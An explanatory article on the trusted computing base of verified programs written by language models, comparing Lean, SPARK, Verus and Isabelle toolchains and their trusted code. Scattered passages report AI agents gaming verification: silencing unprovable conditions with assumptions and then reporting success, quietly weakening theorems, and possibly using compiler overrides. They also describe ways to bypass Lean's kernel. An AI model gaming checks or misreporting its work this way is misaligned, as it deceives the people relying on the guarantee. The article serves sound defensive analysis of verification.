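# The trusted computing base of verified software written by language models

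## How a generated program is checked, and what remains trusted

A language model can write a program and a formal proof that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A separate tool then accepts or rejects the pair by fixed rules, and the result does not depend on how reliable the model is. Engineers call a program that passes this check "verified".

A verified program's guarantees depend on the software that checks its proof, the compiler that turns the accepted code into machine instructions, and the operating system that runs them. A fault in any of these can cause the program to violate a stated guarantee without any check detecting it. The set of all such components is the program's trusted computing base (TCB).

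### The term and its history

The term "trusted computing base" comes from operating system security. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US Department of Defense, used it for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book and finalised in 1985, made the term standard.

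Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explained why the criteria call for a small TCB. Attacking a system can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain, so the main evidence for security has to come from analysing the design. People can analyse a small, simple mechanism in one place far better than a large one spread through the system. Rushby illustrates this with untrusted clerks who process classified folders in offices. The folders are kept in vaults, one for each level of secrecy, and a guard in the hallway decides which vaults a clerk may enter. This works even if the clerks are careless or dishonest, but a connecting door between two offices would let an unclassified clerk read secret papers without passing the guard.

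The Orange Book requires a reference monitor, the component that controls access in a computer system, to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. Rushby observed that only the last of these is a property of the monitor itself, while the first two are properties of the system around it.

The same holds for a proof checker that judges a model's output. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant (a system for writing theorems and proofs that a machine can check), and its kernel decides whether a proof is valid. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes ways to bypass the kernel. Building a malicious proof file can run arbitrary code on the machine that checks it, and low-level functions can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel examining it. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with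 deliberately malicious ones, and for both it recommends a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and checks an exported copy outside the sandbox.

A component is trusted if the guarantee relies on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Anyone who compiles a verified program with the GCC compiler is trusting GCC, whether or not GCC has a bug that affects the program. More thorough testing may show that GCC is trustworthy, but GCC stays in the TCB unless something else checks its output. Reducing the number of trusted components is therefore a separate task from gathering evidence about those that remain.

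### An untrusted producer and a trusted checker

The usual way to shrink the trusted computing base (TCB) is to separate finding an answer from checking it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives an example from access control. To decide whether a user may open a file, a system may have to search databases and contact distant servers. Once it has collected the facts, a very simple algorithm can confirm that they justify access. Only that algorithm and the encryption and keys it uses need to be in the TCB, because no error in the search can make the algorithm grant access wrongly.

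*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied this division to programs, for the case where a host computer has to run machine code from an unknown source. The host's designers publish a safety policy. Its rules give a precondition for each permitted operation, and its interface specifies what holds when the foreign code starts and what must hold when it returns. The producer of the code supplies a proof that the code obeys the policy. The host validates the proof once and can then run the code many times without further checks.

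What ties the proof to the code is a verification condition, a formula computed from the program whose validity implies that the program obeys the policy. Necula's generator works through the instructions and builds a formula for each one out of the formula for its successor. For an instruction *i* that loads the memory word at address *s + n* into register *d*, the rule is in essence:

VC(*i*) = "*s + n* is a readable address" ∧ VC(*i* + 1) with *d* replaced by the contents of *s + n*

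The formula for the whole program can hold only if every address is readable when the program reads it. Loops need an extra annotation, an invariant that holds on every pass. The host computes the formula itself from the code it received, because otherwise a producer could attach a valid proof of an easier formula unrelated to the code. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, validation normally fails. In the rare case where it passes, the altered code is also safe.

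Necula's worked example is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof is about the machine code itself, so the host does not have to trust any compiler. But the policy requires only that the routine read valid memory and, if it finishes, return an integer, so a routine that returned 0 for every list would also pass.

*Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) puts a language model in the role of code producer. The user picks a safety property from a menu, for instance that no file path may lead outside its directory. A generator turns the property into preconditions on every function that touches the file system, and the model must write code that provably meets them in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. GPT-4 succeeded at the first attempt in the one case study, which shows that the scheme can work but gives little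 evidence of how often it would. Of the trusted parts, the generator deserves the most suspicion, because if its preconditions do not imply the safety property, the verifier will accept unsafe code. In the prototype, the researchers wrote these preconditions by hand. They also had to confirm that the preconditions on the generated code did not contradict one another, since a function whose preconditions can never all hold satisfies any specification.

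### One function from request to execution

Suppose a user asks a model, in English, for a function that sorts a list of numbers. A Lean version can follow the treatment in *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course. The request first has to become a specification:

```
def SortSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f l).Perm l
```

The specification requires that, for every list `l` of natural numbers, each element of the output is at most as large as every later one, and the output is a permutation of `l`, with the same elements the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that always returns the empty list satisfies the first, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. If the model omits either condition, it can still write a valid proof of the weaker statement, and no later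 step will detect the omission because none of them checks the specification itself. Only a person who compares the specification with the request, or a test with a known answer, can expose it.

Next comes the code, here an insertion sort:

```
def ins (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [a]
  | b :: rest => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: rest
                 else b :: ins a rest

def isort : List Nat → List Nat
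  | [] => []
  | a :: rest => ins a (isort rest)
```

The first function inserts a number into its place in a sorted list, and the second sorts the tail of a list and inserts the head. Suppose the model omits `b` from the result in the last branch of `ins`. Then `isort` loses elements and turns [2, 1] into [2]. The theorem `SortSpec isort` is now false, and a false theorem has no proof in a sound logic, so the kernel will reject every proof the model attempts. Verification works best against faults of this kind, including ones that show up only on inputs nobody thought to test.

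The proof for the correct code goes by induction on the list and uses two lemmas: `ins a l` is a permutation of `a` followed by `l`, and inserting into a sorted list gives a sorted list. The harder case of the second lemma is when `a` is larger than the head `b`. Then `b` stays in front, so the proof must show that `b` is at most as large as every element behind it. By the first lemma, those elements are `a` and the elements of the old tail. A model would normally write such a proof with tactics, which are commands that construct the proof automatically. Tactics are large and complicated programs, but they don't have to be trusted, because each one has to produce a complete proof term for the kernel to check, as The Lean Language Reference explains.

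A model can also leave a proof unfinished. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean treats it as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals it, but someone has to run the command. The same problem arose in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026), where AI coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language built for verification. Human review found that an agent had silenced conditions it could not prove, using a SPARK statement that tells the verifier to assume a fact, and had then reported success.

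Lean's front end translates the source text into the kernel's language before the kernel checks it. A mistake in translating the code does not undermine the theorem, because the proof has to fit the translated code. But a mistake in translating the specification can change what the theorem means. For example, if an imported file redefines the symbol ≤ so that it holds between any two numbers, the theorem looks the same on the screen, but any rearrangement of the input satisfies it, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The Lean manual therefore advises readers who doubt a theorem's meaning to check its notation and every definition it refers to.

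The kernel then checks the proof. If it has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept something false, the earlier steps no longer guarantee anything, and no later step checks the proof again. To guard against this, the user can export the proof and run an independent checker, written separately for the same logic. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, explains that with several such checkers, the user has to trust only that no flaw is common to all of them.

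The theorem is about `isort`, a definition in Lean's logic, but the user wants an executable file. Lean's compiler translates the definition into C, and another compiler, such as clang, translates the C into machine code. *Trust* reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what the user relies on for this translation, which includes both compilers and the overrides. Overrides are annotations that make the compiler replace a definition with different code, usually for speed. The kernel does not compare the replacement with the original, so a model could prove `isort` correct, attach an override to it, and deliver a program that runs something else.

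Even a well-meant replacement can introduce errors. *Running Coq Programs in OCaml*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, translates programs from Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, into the ordinary programming language OCaml. Using the same kind of sort, it shows that the translated program by default stores the number 7 as a chain of seven linked cells, which is very slow. OCaml's built-in integers are fast but limited in range, while Coq's natural numbers have no upper limit. Replacing Coq's comparison with OCaml's is sound, since the two agree on every machine integer. Replacing addition is unsound, because a sum that is too large for a machine integer wraps around. A sort still works after these replacements because it only compares numbers, but a verified function that totals an invoice might return the wrong amount.

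Finally, running the program requires a runtime (the support code that allocates memory and handles input and output), an operating system and a processor. It also requires code that reads the user's file into a list and prints the result. The theorem does not cover this code, so the proof would still hold if the code dropped the last line of the file and the output was sorted but missing a number. An ordinary test would probably find this error.

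### The guarantee is a conditional

The proof and the compilation each contribute one half of the guarantee:

1. If the logic is sound, the checker is correct and the front end translated the specification faithfully, then for every list *l*, `isort l` is a sorted permutation of *l*.
2. If the compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware are correct, then the running program, given *l*, returns `isort l`.

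If all these components are correct, the running program meets the written specification. If one is faulty, the program may still be correct, since a compiler bug, for example, may never affect this particular code, but we lose the reason for believing that it is. If *p₁, …, pₙ* are the probabilities that each component has a fault affecting this program, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most *p₁ + … + pₙ*. People seldom have good estimates of these probabilities, but the sum shows why they prefer few, simple components.

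The specification belongs in the TCB if the guarantee is that the program does what the user asked, which is usually the guarantee people care about. If the guarantee is only that the program meets `SortSpec`, the specification is part of the claim rather than a trusted component.

Some projects include a trust manifest, which lists everything that the verification of their software still assumes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which had AI agents build verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, includes one. For one family of checkers, it lists a proof assistant's kernel and the language system it runs on, the code generator that turns verified definitions into source code, a compiler, several input parsers, and the code that maps a result to a printed verdict. An error in that last piece of code could make a checker print the wrong verdict even when its result is correct.

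The approach is attractive because none of the conditions involve trusting the model. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, says that with a verified compiler only the specification and the proof checker remain to be trusted. The runtime and the hardware must also be trusted, though the essay omits them. It also reports that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, which compromises the specification.

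A proof removes the need to trust the model only for properties that the specification states. `SortSpec` does not mention time, so the user still relies on the model's choice of algorithm for speed. Insertion sort can need about *n*²/2 comparisons for a list of *n* numbers, which is 500 billion for a million numbers. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* discusses the function's time and memory use but proves nothing about either. In Philipp's collection, the verifier established only that the code for ML-KEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has no run-time errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. The proof does not show that the code computes ML-KEM, so users depend on the agent and on standard test cases for that. No functional proof in the collection covers leaks of secrets through timing, so Philipp tested for those with separate tools.

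### Type checkers and proof checkers

Most programmers already use a check of this kind, the type checker, every day. It accepts code only if the code follows the language's typing rules, and it applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the code. Rust's type checker is among the strictest in wide use. Outside blocks marked `unsafe`, it rules out several classes of memory faults, such as using memory after the program has released it. This guarantee again depends on the Rust compiler being correct, and on the correctness of all the `unsafe` code that the program uses, including code in the standard library.

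It does not extend to what the program computes. A Rust function that takes a list of numbers, promises a list of numbers and always returns an empty one passes the type checker. Proofs can reach further, though how much further depends on what somebody chose to prove:

| Property of a sort function | Safe Rust, type checking | Proof of no run-time errors | Proof of `SortSpec` in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
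| Returns a list of numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Reads only valid memory | yes | yes | yes, if the compiler and runtime are correct |
| Never stops on a bad array index | no; a run-time check halts the program | yes | yes; the code uses no array indices |
| Output is the input in order | no | no | yes |
| Finishes quickly | no | no | no |

The mechanisms are more similar than they appear in the table. In Lean, a theorem is a type and its proof is a value of that type, so the kernel checks a proof of `SortSpec isort` by type checking it. Necula drew the same analogy between types and safety proofs, and noted that ordinary type systems have trouble expressing some of the rules an operating system needs, such as the correct use of locks. The advantage of a proof assistant is its richer types. Somebody has to write the proof, but language models have greatly reduced that work.

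### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if everything it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts everything valid. The guarantee depends only on soundness, because we conclude that the theorem holds when the checker accepts a proof, and conclude nothing when it rejects one. If the kernel wrongly rejected the proof about `isort`, the user would have no verified sort, but nobody would hold a false belief about a program. Lampson and colleagues asked for the same asymmetry in access control and called it "fail-secure", meaning that a broken untrusted component may cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but not to grant access it should have refused. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) wanted the same standard for a tool that compares submitted proofs with reference statements. It would be fine for the tool to reject some good proofs, but a single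 wrong acceptance should be treated as seriously as a bug in the kernel.

Developers accept that practical checkers are incomplete. Rust's type checker rejects some programs that would never have misused memory. SPARK's verifier passes most of its conditions to SMT solvers, which are programs that automatically decide whether logical formulas over integers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. These solvers sometimes fail to prove a true formula. Philipp reports that this happened with a fact about byte positions in ML-KEM and an identity about rearranging an 8 × 8 block of bits in the AES cipher. The agent proved both in Isabelle, an interactive proof assistant, so the solvers' failures did not weaken the guarantee.

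The consequences of the two kinds of error differ more when a model writes the program. A model can submit thousands of attempts, and if the checker has a soundness bug, each attempt is another chance to hit it, even if the model is not looking for one. With a sound checker, the extra attempts only use computing time, since none of them can get a false theorem accepted. Rejections can still do harm indirectly. When Philipp's agent could not get its conditions through the verifier, it turned to assumed facts, which would have undermined the guarantee if nobody had read the code.

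## Inventories: what four toolchains trust and how much code that is

The simplest evidence about a TCB is an inventory, which lists the components a verdict depends on, often with their sizes. An inventory shows where a fault could make a guarantee false, but not whether such a fault exists.

### Four toolchains side by side

The table below compares Lean and SPARK with Verus and Isabelle. Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Isabelle can also be used for programming, because its code generator produces source code in Standard ML. The Lean column draws on *Trust*, the SPARK column on Philipp, and the other two mainly on *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

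| | Lean with its own compiler | Verus with z3 and rustc | Ada/SPARK with GNATprove and GCC | Isabelle with Standard ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted to judge proofs | kernel, or an independent checker | the SMT solver z3 | several SMT solvers, among them CVC5 and Z3 | kernel, and Poly/ML, the system it runs on |
| Trusted to translate into logic | front end, for the theorem's statement | front end and generator of solver queries | GNATprove and Why3, which generate the verification conditions | front end, for the theorem's statement |
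| Trusted without proof | overrides | function bodies marked `external_body` | packages marked `SPARK_Mode => Off` | hand-written parsers and output code |
| Trusted to produce the executable | Lean's compiler, then clang | rustc and Rust's standard library | GNAT/GCC | code generator, then the compiler MLton |
| Checked, so not trusted | tactics, proofs, and the definitions a theorem covers | code and proof hints, against the specification | code and loop invariants, against the specification | tactics, proofs, and the definitions a theorem covers |

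All four also depend on the specification, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware.

The toolchains differ most in how they check correctness. The kernels of Lean and Isabelle check every step of a proof. Verus translates a function and its specification, through two intermediate languages, into queries for z3, which searches for counterexamples. If z3 returns "unsat" for every query, meaning that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the function without checking a proof. A function that violates its specification can therefore pass if z3 returns a wrong result or the translation produces the wrong query.

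SPARK uses the same method with more solvers. Philipp's project ran four: Alt-Ergo, Colibri, CVC5 and Z3. A verification condition counts as proved if any one solver proves it, so each extra solver proves more conditions but also adds a program whose soundness bugs would go unnoticed. Adding a second, independent proof checker also lengthens the inventory by one entry, but requiring both checkers to accept the same proof lowers the risk of error, since a false proof would have to get past both.

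The choice of proof method can also change what a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and the kernel accepts the result. The tactic `bv_decide`, for example, works this way. Native evaluation is fast, but it makes the theorem depend on Lean's compiler and on every override in the libraries involved, which otherwise matter only for the executable. For such proofs, the command `#print axioms` lists `Lean.trustCompiler`. Independent checkers cannot recheck these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

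### How large the trusted parts are

Published sizes for Lean's kernel are estimates. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users for a concrete number. Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 lines for the kernel, and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two external checkers, including code for printing results legibly. Van Doorn claimed no great authority and added that the kernel has no sharp boundary with the rest of Lean. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++. Different ideas of where the kernel ends could explain the fourfold gap, but neither source describes a counting method.

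The figure also depends on which checker a user runs. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean proof checkers, had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. A checker also depends on code beyond its own. As *Trust* points out, Lean's logic has special support for natural numbers and strings, so an external checker probably relies on a library for large integers, and always on the compiler or interpreter for the language it is written in.

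*From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) puts the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC5 at hundreds of thousands of lines each. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it makes each solver at least ten times as large as the highest estimate for Lean's kernel.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) collects the sizes of three older checkers for higher-order logic, the logic that Isabelle/HOL uses. One had a core of about 530 lines and another a kernel of about 750. The third, built for efficiency, had 10,917 lines, including a parser of 2,297 and a core of 5,715. None of these is Isabelle's kernel, but they show how much checkers for nearly the same logic can vary in size.

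Appel's team wanted to know how small a useful TCB could be. They built a checker for proof-carrying code on the Sparc processor. The safety theorem required that a program never execute an illegal instruction or access memory outside a given range. The result had 2,668 trusted lines:

| Part of the checker | Lines |
|---|---|
| Axioms of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Encoding of Sparc instructions | 460 |
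| Effects of Sparc instructions | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser, in C | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms, in C | 167 |
| Everything else in C | 208 |

Only 167 lines check whether a proof is valid. The first four rows total 1,865 lines of specification, most of which describes the processor. By comparison, the trusted parts of Java virtual machines, which also have to run foreign code safely, came to between 50,000 and 200,000 lines.

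Appel and colleagues also described a way to remove the C compiler from the TCB. Their checker uses no library functions and only two operating system calls, and it compiles to 3,900 Sparc instructions, which a person could compare with the C source. They called this comparison tedious but feasible and did not report doing it.

### The ratio in a project written by agents

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* breaks down its trusted code. The project's AI agents wrote each specification in Isabelle, then copied it line by line into Verus to verify a faster checker in Rust. The paper calls these copies mirrors. The agents produced 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, for a total of 131,898. The table adds up the trusted code and compares each running total with that number. The last two rows use assumed sizes for illustration.

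| Trusted code | Lines | Running total | Relative to 131,898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle specifications | 2,546 | 2,546 | 1.9% |
| Verus mirrors | 2,538 | 5,084 | 3.9% |
| Parsers and drivers in Standard ML | 5,649 | 10,733 | 8.1% |
| Verus parser | 1,659 | 12,392 | 9.4% |
| Input/output code | 1,150 | 13,542 | 10.3% |
| Process tools | 1,357 | 14,899 | 11.3% |
| Kernel, if it has 20,000 lines | 20,000 | 34,899 | 26% |
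| Compilers and libraries, if they have 1,000,000 lines | 1,000,000 | 1,034,899 | 785% |

Excluding compilers and kernels, the toolchain has about one trusted line for every ten that the agents wrote in Isabelle and Rust. The process tools, which protect the specifications from the agents and check the trust manifest, add one percentage point to this ratio.

The assumed kernel size is van Doorn's guess for Lean, used because it at least describes a real kernel. A million lines is a cautious round number for rustc, the LLVM libraries it uses to generate machine code, the Standard ML systems and the standard libraries. With these included, there are almost eight trusted lines for every line in the agents' total. There is more trusted code than agents' code as long as the kernels, compilers and libraries exceed about 117,000 lines, so their exact sizes hardly affect which is larger.

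The trusted share of the code also differs by language. The trusted specifications are 5.7% of the Isabelle code, and the mirrors, parser and input/output code are 6.1% of the Rust. The agents wrote 7,545 lines of Standard ML by hand, none of them proofs, and 5,649 of those lines (75%) are trusted. The 75% somewhat overstates how much must be trusted, because the paper counts whole files, including routines whose output a verified checker examines later.

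Of the trusted code in the first five rows, a human reviewed the specifications and the mirrors, which total 5,084 lines. No human reviewed the other 8,458 lines (62%), which relied on tests and on comparison between separate implementations.

No single verdict depends on all 13,542 lines. A verdict from the slower checker for propositional formulas, which is generated from Isabelle, depends on 26 lines of specification and 324 of parser and driver, plus Isabelle and its compilers. A verdict from the Rust checker for SMT answers depends on 3,151 lines, plus Verus and rustc. Most kinds of answer have two checkers, so the total includes a lot of code that exists only to catch errors in other code. Removing the second checkers would reduce the total but make users less safe.

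These ratios are different from the ratio of proof to program. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 to 1, for a compiler engine verified down to machine code. That ratio measures the work of proving, since nobody has to trust a proof that a kernel has checked. It excludes the generated processor models, which the theorem does depend on. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) gives numbers that are more useful for an audit. It reports 34,034 lines of proof about GPU programs and 2,629 lines of definitions that model the GPU's instruction language. A mistake in those definitions could make the theorems irrelevant to real hardware.

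### What a line count cannot show

Appel and colleagues used lines of code to approximate how much effort a person needs to understand a program, and called the measure crude but better than none. The design of their checker shows how crude it is. The checker stores its axioms and definitions as a graph, and the 1,865 lines of specification become 22,270 graph nodes. The team could have put the graph directly into the program and left out the 428-line parser, but no person could have read the graph.

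The team also had to decide how explicit the specification should be. An earlier version of about 1,700 lines left out many types, which a tool called Twelf filled in. Trusting that version would have added about 5,000 lines of Twelf to the TCB. Letting Twelf write out all the types would have removed this dependency but expanded the specification to 11,000 lines. Instead, the team rewrote it by hand with every type explicit, which added only 124 lines. All three versions describe the same processor, so most of the difference in size comes from notation.

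Differences in programming language also distort the comparison. By the team's rule of thumb, ML (the family that includes Standard ML) is about twice as concise as C for this kind of work, so their 803 lines of C would correspond to about 400 lines of ML.

A line count also doesn't measure the evidence that code is correct. *Keel* (2026), a checker for proof-carrying code inside the Linux kernel, has 6,616 lines of C, eight times as many as Appel's. But its developers generated the C from a program about which they had proved theorems in Lean, and those proofs are fourteen times the size of the program. Appel's team had no such proof for their C code, and argued that such a proof would have to rest on a larger trusted base than the checker itself. Which checker deserves more trust depends on how much a user trusts Lean and the step that prints the C.

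Estimating risk from code size requires a bug rate per line, and a rate from one kind of program may not apply to another. Appel's team cite one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, their checker would contain about one such bug and a million-line compiler more than 300. Both estimates are unreliable, because programmers wrote the checker with far more care than those 1990s browsers, and many people have used and tested the compilers for years. Most compiler bugs would also never affect the particular checker being compiled.

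The last point is weaker if somebody is looking for such a bug. Robert Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in a compiler or computer would make a proof checker accept a false proof. Appel's team quote him and reply that an attacker can study the checker and its compiler, then design a proof that triggers the fault. The risk therefore depends on how much control an outsider has over the input. A parser that reads files from strangers is more exposed than a tool that runs only on the developers' own code, even if both have 1,500 lines. When a model writes the program and its proof, the verifier's front end is exposed in the same way as the parser, because it processes text that nobody has vetted.

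Sometimes the programming language helps identify the risky lines. *safeL4* (2026) describes an operating system kernel in Rust with 11,688 lines, of which 1,765, or 15.1%, are `unsafe` code that the type checker cannot fully check. An auditor looking for memory errors would start with those. But the finished system also contains parts of Rust's standard libraries, which make up a large share of the trusted code when the developers count the code they link into it. The paper warns that neither count fully represents the TCB.

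### Lines, components and assumptions

One can also count components or assumptions instead of lines. The three measures can give different results for a single change, as spec-to-rest's *TCB audit* shows. The project's tool checks software specifications by translating them into formulas for z3. At first, a hand-written translator of about 1,900 lines handled every check. For the main checks, the developers replaced it with a translator that Isabelle generates from verified definitions, and wrote about 250 lines of code, the "bridge", to pass the result to z3.

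The audit estimates that these checks no longer depend on about half of the old translator, so the TCB shrank by several hundred lines. The number of trusted components grew, however. The audit counts only the bridge as new, but verdicts now also depend on Isabelle's code generator, which the audit lists as trusted. The number of assumptions also grew, because in some cases not covered by the soundness theorem, the bridge is correct only if the specification is well typed. The change was probably still an improvement, because a theorem now covers most of the translation, which none of the three counts measures.

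Counting components helps identify whom to ask about updates and known bugs, but the number depends on how finely someone divides the software. "rustc" can count as one component or as a front end, LLVM and a linker. A list can look short because it groups a lot of code under one name.

Assumptions describe what has to be true more directly than line counts do. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) states its trusted base as a 9,921-line checker, a 5,909-line Lean development, and two assumptions that its model of the programming language matches the software that runs the programs. The line count is too high in one respect, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs and only the definitions and theorem statements need trust. The two assumptions are easy to overlook next to these numbers, but they may cover a large program that neither count includes.

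Software can count some assumptions automatically. In Lean, `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. *Keel* and *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* both report only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out unfinished proofs and added axioms. The command does not detect assumptions written as definitions. The PTX paper, for instance, states its rules for GPU memory behavior as ordinary definitions. If the real GPU behaves differently, the program can fail even though the theorems are still valid and the axiom count is unchanged.

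### What published trust lists leave out

Philipp's SPARK report contains a trust list without line counts. It has five entries:

- The specification has to match the published standard. An agent wrote it and a human reviewed it.
- Secrets could leak through timing or other side channels.
- Some packages lie outside the part of the language that GNATprove can analyse, such as the code that gets random numbers from Linux or handles network connections. GNATprove checks that other code uses these packages according to their contracts, and ignores what is inside them.
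- GNAT/GCC could compile a correct program into incorrect machine code.
- The toolchain, its dependencies, the test vectors and the generated tests all have to be sound. Philipp did not audit the tests separately, and warns that an agent can build the same mistake into a program and its tests.

The last entry, "toolchain", covers by far the most code. It groups together GNATprove, Why3 and four solvers, although a soundness bug in any of them could invalidate a proof. The second entry, side channels, belongs in the TCB only if the guarantee promises secrecy. A timing leak does not make a proved statement false, because the statements do not mention time. Side channels otherwise belong on a separate list of what the guarantee does not cover, which users also need.

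Other lists draw the line elsewhere:

| | *Trust* | Philipp | *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* | spec-to-rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler of the final program | listed | listed | listed | not listed |
| Operating system | listed | only as a source of random numbers and network connections | attacks excluded | not listed |
| Hardware | listed | not listed | attacks excluded | not listed |
| Build machine | its hardware and operating system | toolchain and dependencies | attacks excluded | not listed |
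| Side channels | not listed | listed | not in the manifest | not listed |

*Trust* covers physical threats most extensively, reproducing a list that includes firmware, attached debuggers, magnets near the hard drive and cosmic rays. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine, but it does so in its threat model, which is separate from its trust manifest. Someone who reads only the manifest could conclude that these parts need no trust. The manifest is more precise about the software. According to the manifest, z3 is no longer trusted for certified queries, but 87 proof obligations in Verus's standard library still depend on z3's answers being correct.

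Short descriptions of a TCB tend to omit the most. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* calls Lean's kernel the only element of the TCB for its main theorems. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, even the strictest procedure it recommends also depends on the soundness of the logic, the tool that compares the proof with the intended statement, the sandbox, and the absence of human error in that statement.

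## Proofs about the proof checker

A kernel of a few thousand lines can still contain a mistake. A proof that it never accepts a false theorem would be much stronger evidence of its reliability than its small size. Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with two kernels that have such a proof, and in November mathematicians used both kernels to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Following a kernel through one small theorem is the easiest way to see what these proofs establish.

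### What a kernel does with a proof

The theorem states that adding one to a number gives its successor, the next number:

```
statement:  ∀ n : Nat, n + 1 = succ n
proof:      fun (n : Nat) => refl (succ n)
```

In Lean, `refl a` is the basic proof that `a` equals itself. A statement is a type and its proof is a value of that type, so the kernel has to confirm that the proof has the statement as its type. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes how the kernel does this.

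The kernel first infers a type for the proof. The proof is a function, so the kernel checks that `Nat` is a type, creates a fresh variable `n` of that type, and infers a type for the function's body. The body, `refl (succ n)`, proves `succ n = succ n`, so the whole function has type `∀ n : Nat, succ n = succ n`.

This differs from the statement, which has `n + 1` on the left. The kernel now tests whether the two types are definitionally equal, meaning equal after computation. Both are equations that begin with `∀ n : Nat` and have the same right-hand side, so the kernel only has to compare `succ n` with `n + 1`.

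To compare them, the kernel reduces `n + 1`, replacing the addition with its definition, which works by recursion on the second number:

```
a + 0       becomes   a
a + succ b  becomes   succ (a + b)
```

The number 1 is `succ 0`, so `n + 1` becomes `succ (n + 0)`. Both sides now start with `succ`, so the kernel compares the arguments. It reduces `n + 0` to `n`, finds the same variable on both sides, and accepts the theorem. It then adds the theorem to the environment, the record of everything it has accepted.

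The statement `0 + n = n` is also true, but the kernel rejects `refl n` as its proof. Addition is defined by cases on its second number, here an unknown `n`, so neither rule applies and the kernel can't simplify `0 + n`. The user has to prove the statement by induction. An equality test that accepted unequal numbers as equal would be unsound. If it returned "true" for 0 and 1, the kernel would accept `refl 0` as a proof of `0 = 1`, and every other statement would follow.

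Speed also matters most in the equality test. Its worst case is far too slow to run, so the kernel relies on shortcuts. It stores pairs it has already found equal, compares the inputs of two calls to the same function before unfolding the function, and computes with large numbers directly instead of counting successors. Every shortcut has to agree with the logic's rules. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found expressions in Lean's logic that never finish reducing, so the test can run forever. Carneiro's kernel stops after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

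The kernel must also decide which new types to admit. `Nat` itself comes from a short declaration:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

From this the kernel generates a recursor, a function that supports both recursion and induction on numbers, together with the reduction rules for it. The rules for addition above come from the recursor. Some declarations would make the logic inconsistent, and the kernel has to refuse them. An example is a type whose values contain functions that refute the type:

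```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

If a type `Bad` has one constructor, `mk`, which takes a function from `Bad` to `False`, then every value of `Bad` contains such a function. Applying that function to the value itself gives a proof of `False`, so we can define a function `g` that turns any value of `Bad` into a proof of `False`. Then `mk g` is a value of `Bad`, and `g (mk g)` is a proof of `False`. Lean's kernel prevents this by rejecting any type whose constructor takes a function with that type as its input.

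Nested types, in which the new type appears inside another one, need more work. An example is a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. The kernel rewrites such a declaration as a group of types that refer to one another, checks the group, and translates the result back. A soundness bug in this code, which became known in July 2026, prompted much of the recent effort to verify kernels.

### Stored proofs and protected theorems

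One of the two main ways proof assistants keep out invalid theorems is to store each proof as an object that can be checked. Lean and Rocq do this, in the tradition of Automath, which N. G. de Bruijn began developing in the late 1960s. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small, simple program can check the proofs it produces, which makes independent checkers possible.

Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, took a different approach that Isabelle and HOL Light still follow. Milner designed the programming language ML for this purpose, as Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls. The kernel defines a type of theorems and a few functions that produce them, along these lines:

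```
type thm
val refl  : term -> thm          (* gives t = t *)
val trans : thm -> thm -> thm    (* from a = b and b = c, gives a = c *)
```

The type `thm` is abstract, so code outside the kernel can build a theorem only by calling these functions. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to build one another way. To prove `n + 1 = succ n`, a program would obtain `n + 1 = succ (n + 0)` and `succ (n + 0) = succ n` from the definition of addition, then join them with `trans`. Afterwards the system keeps only the theorem, not its proof.

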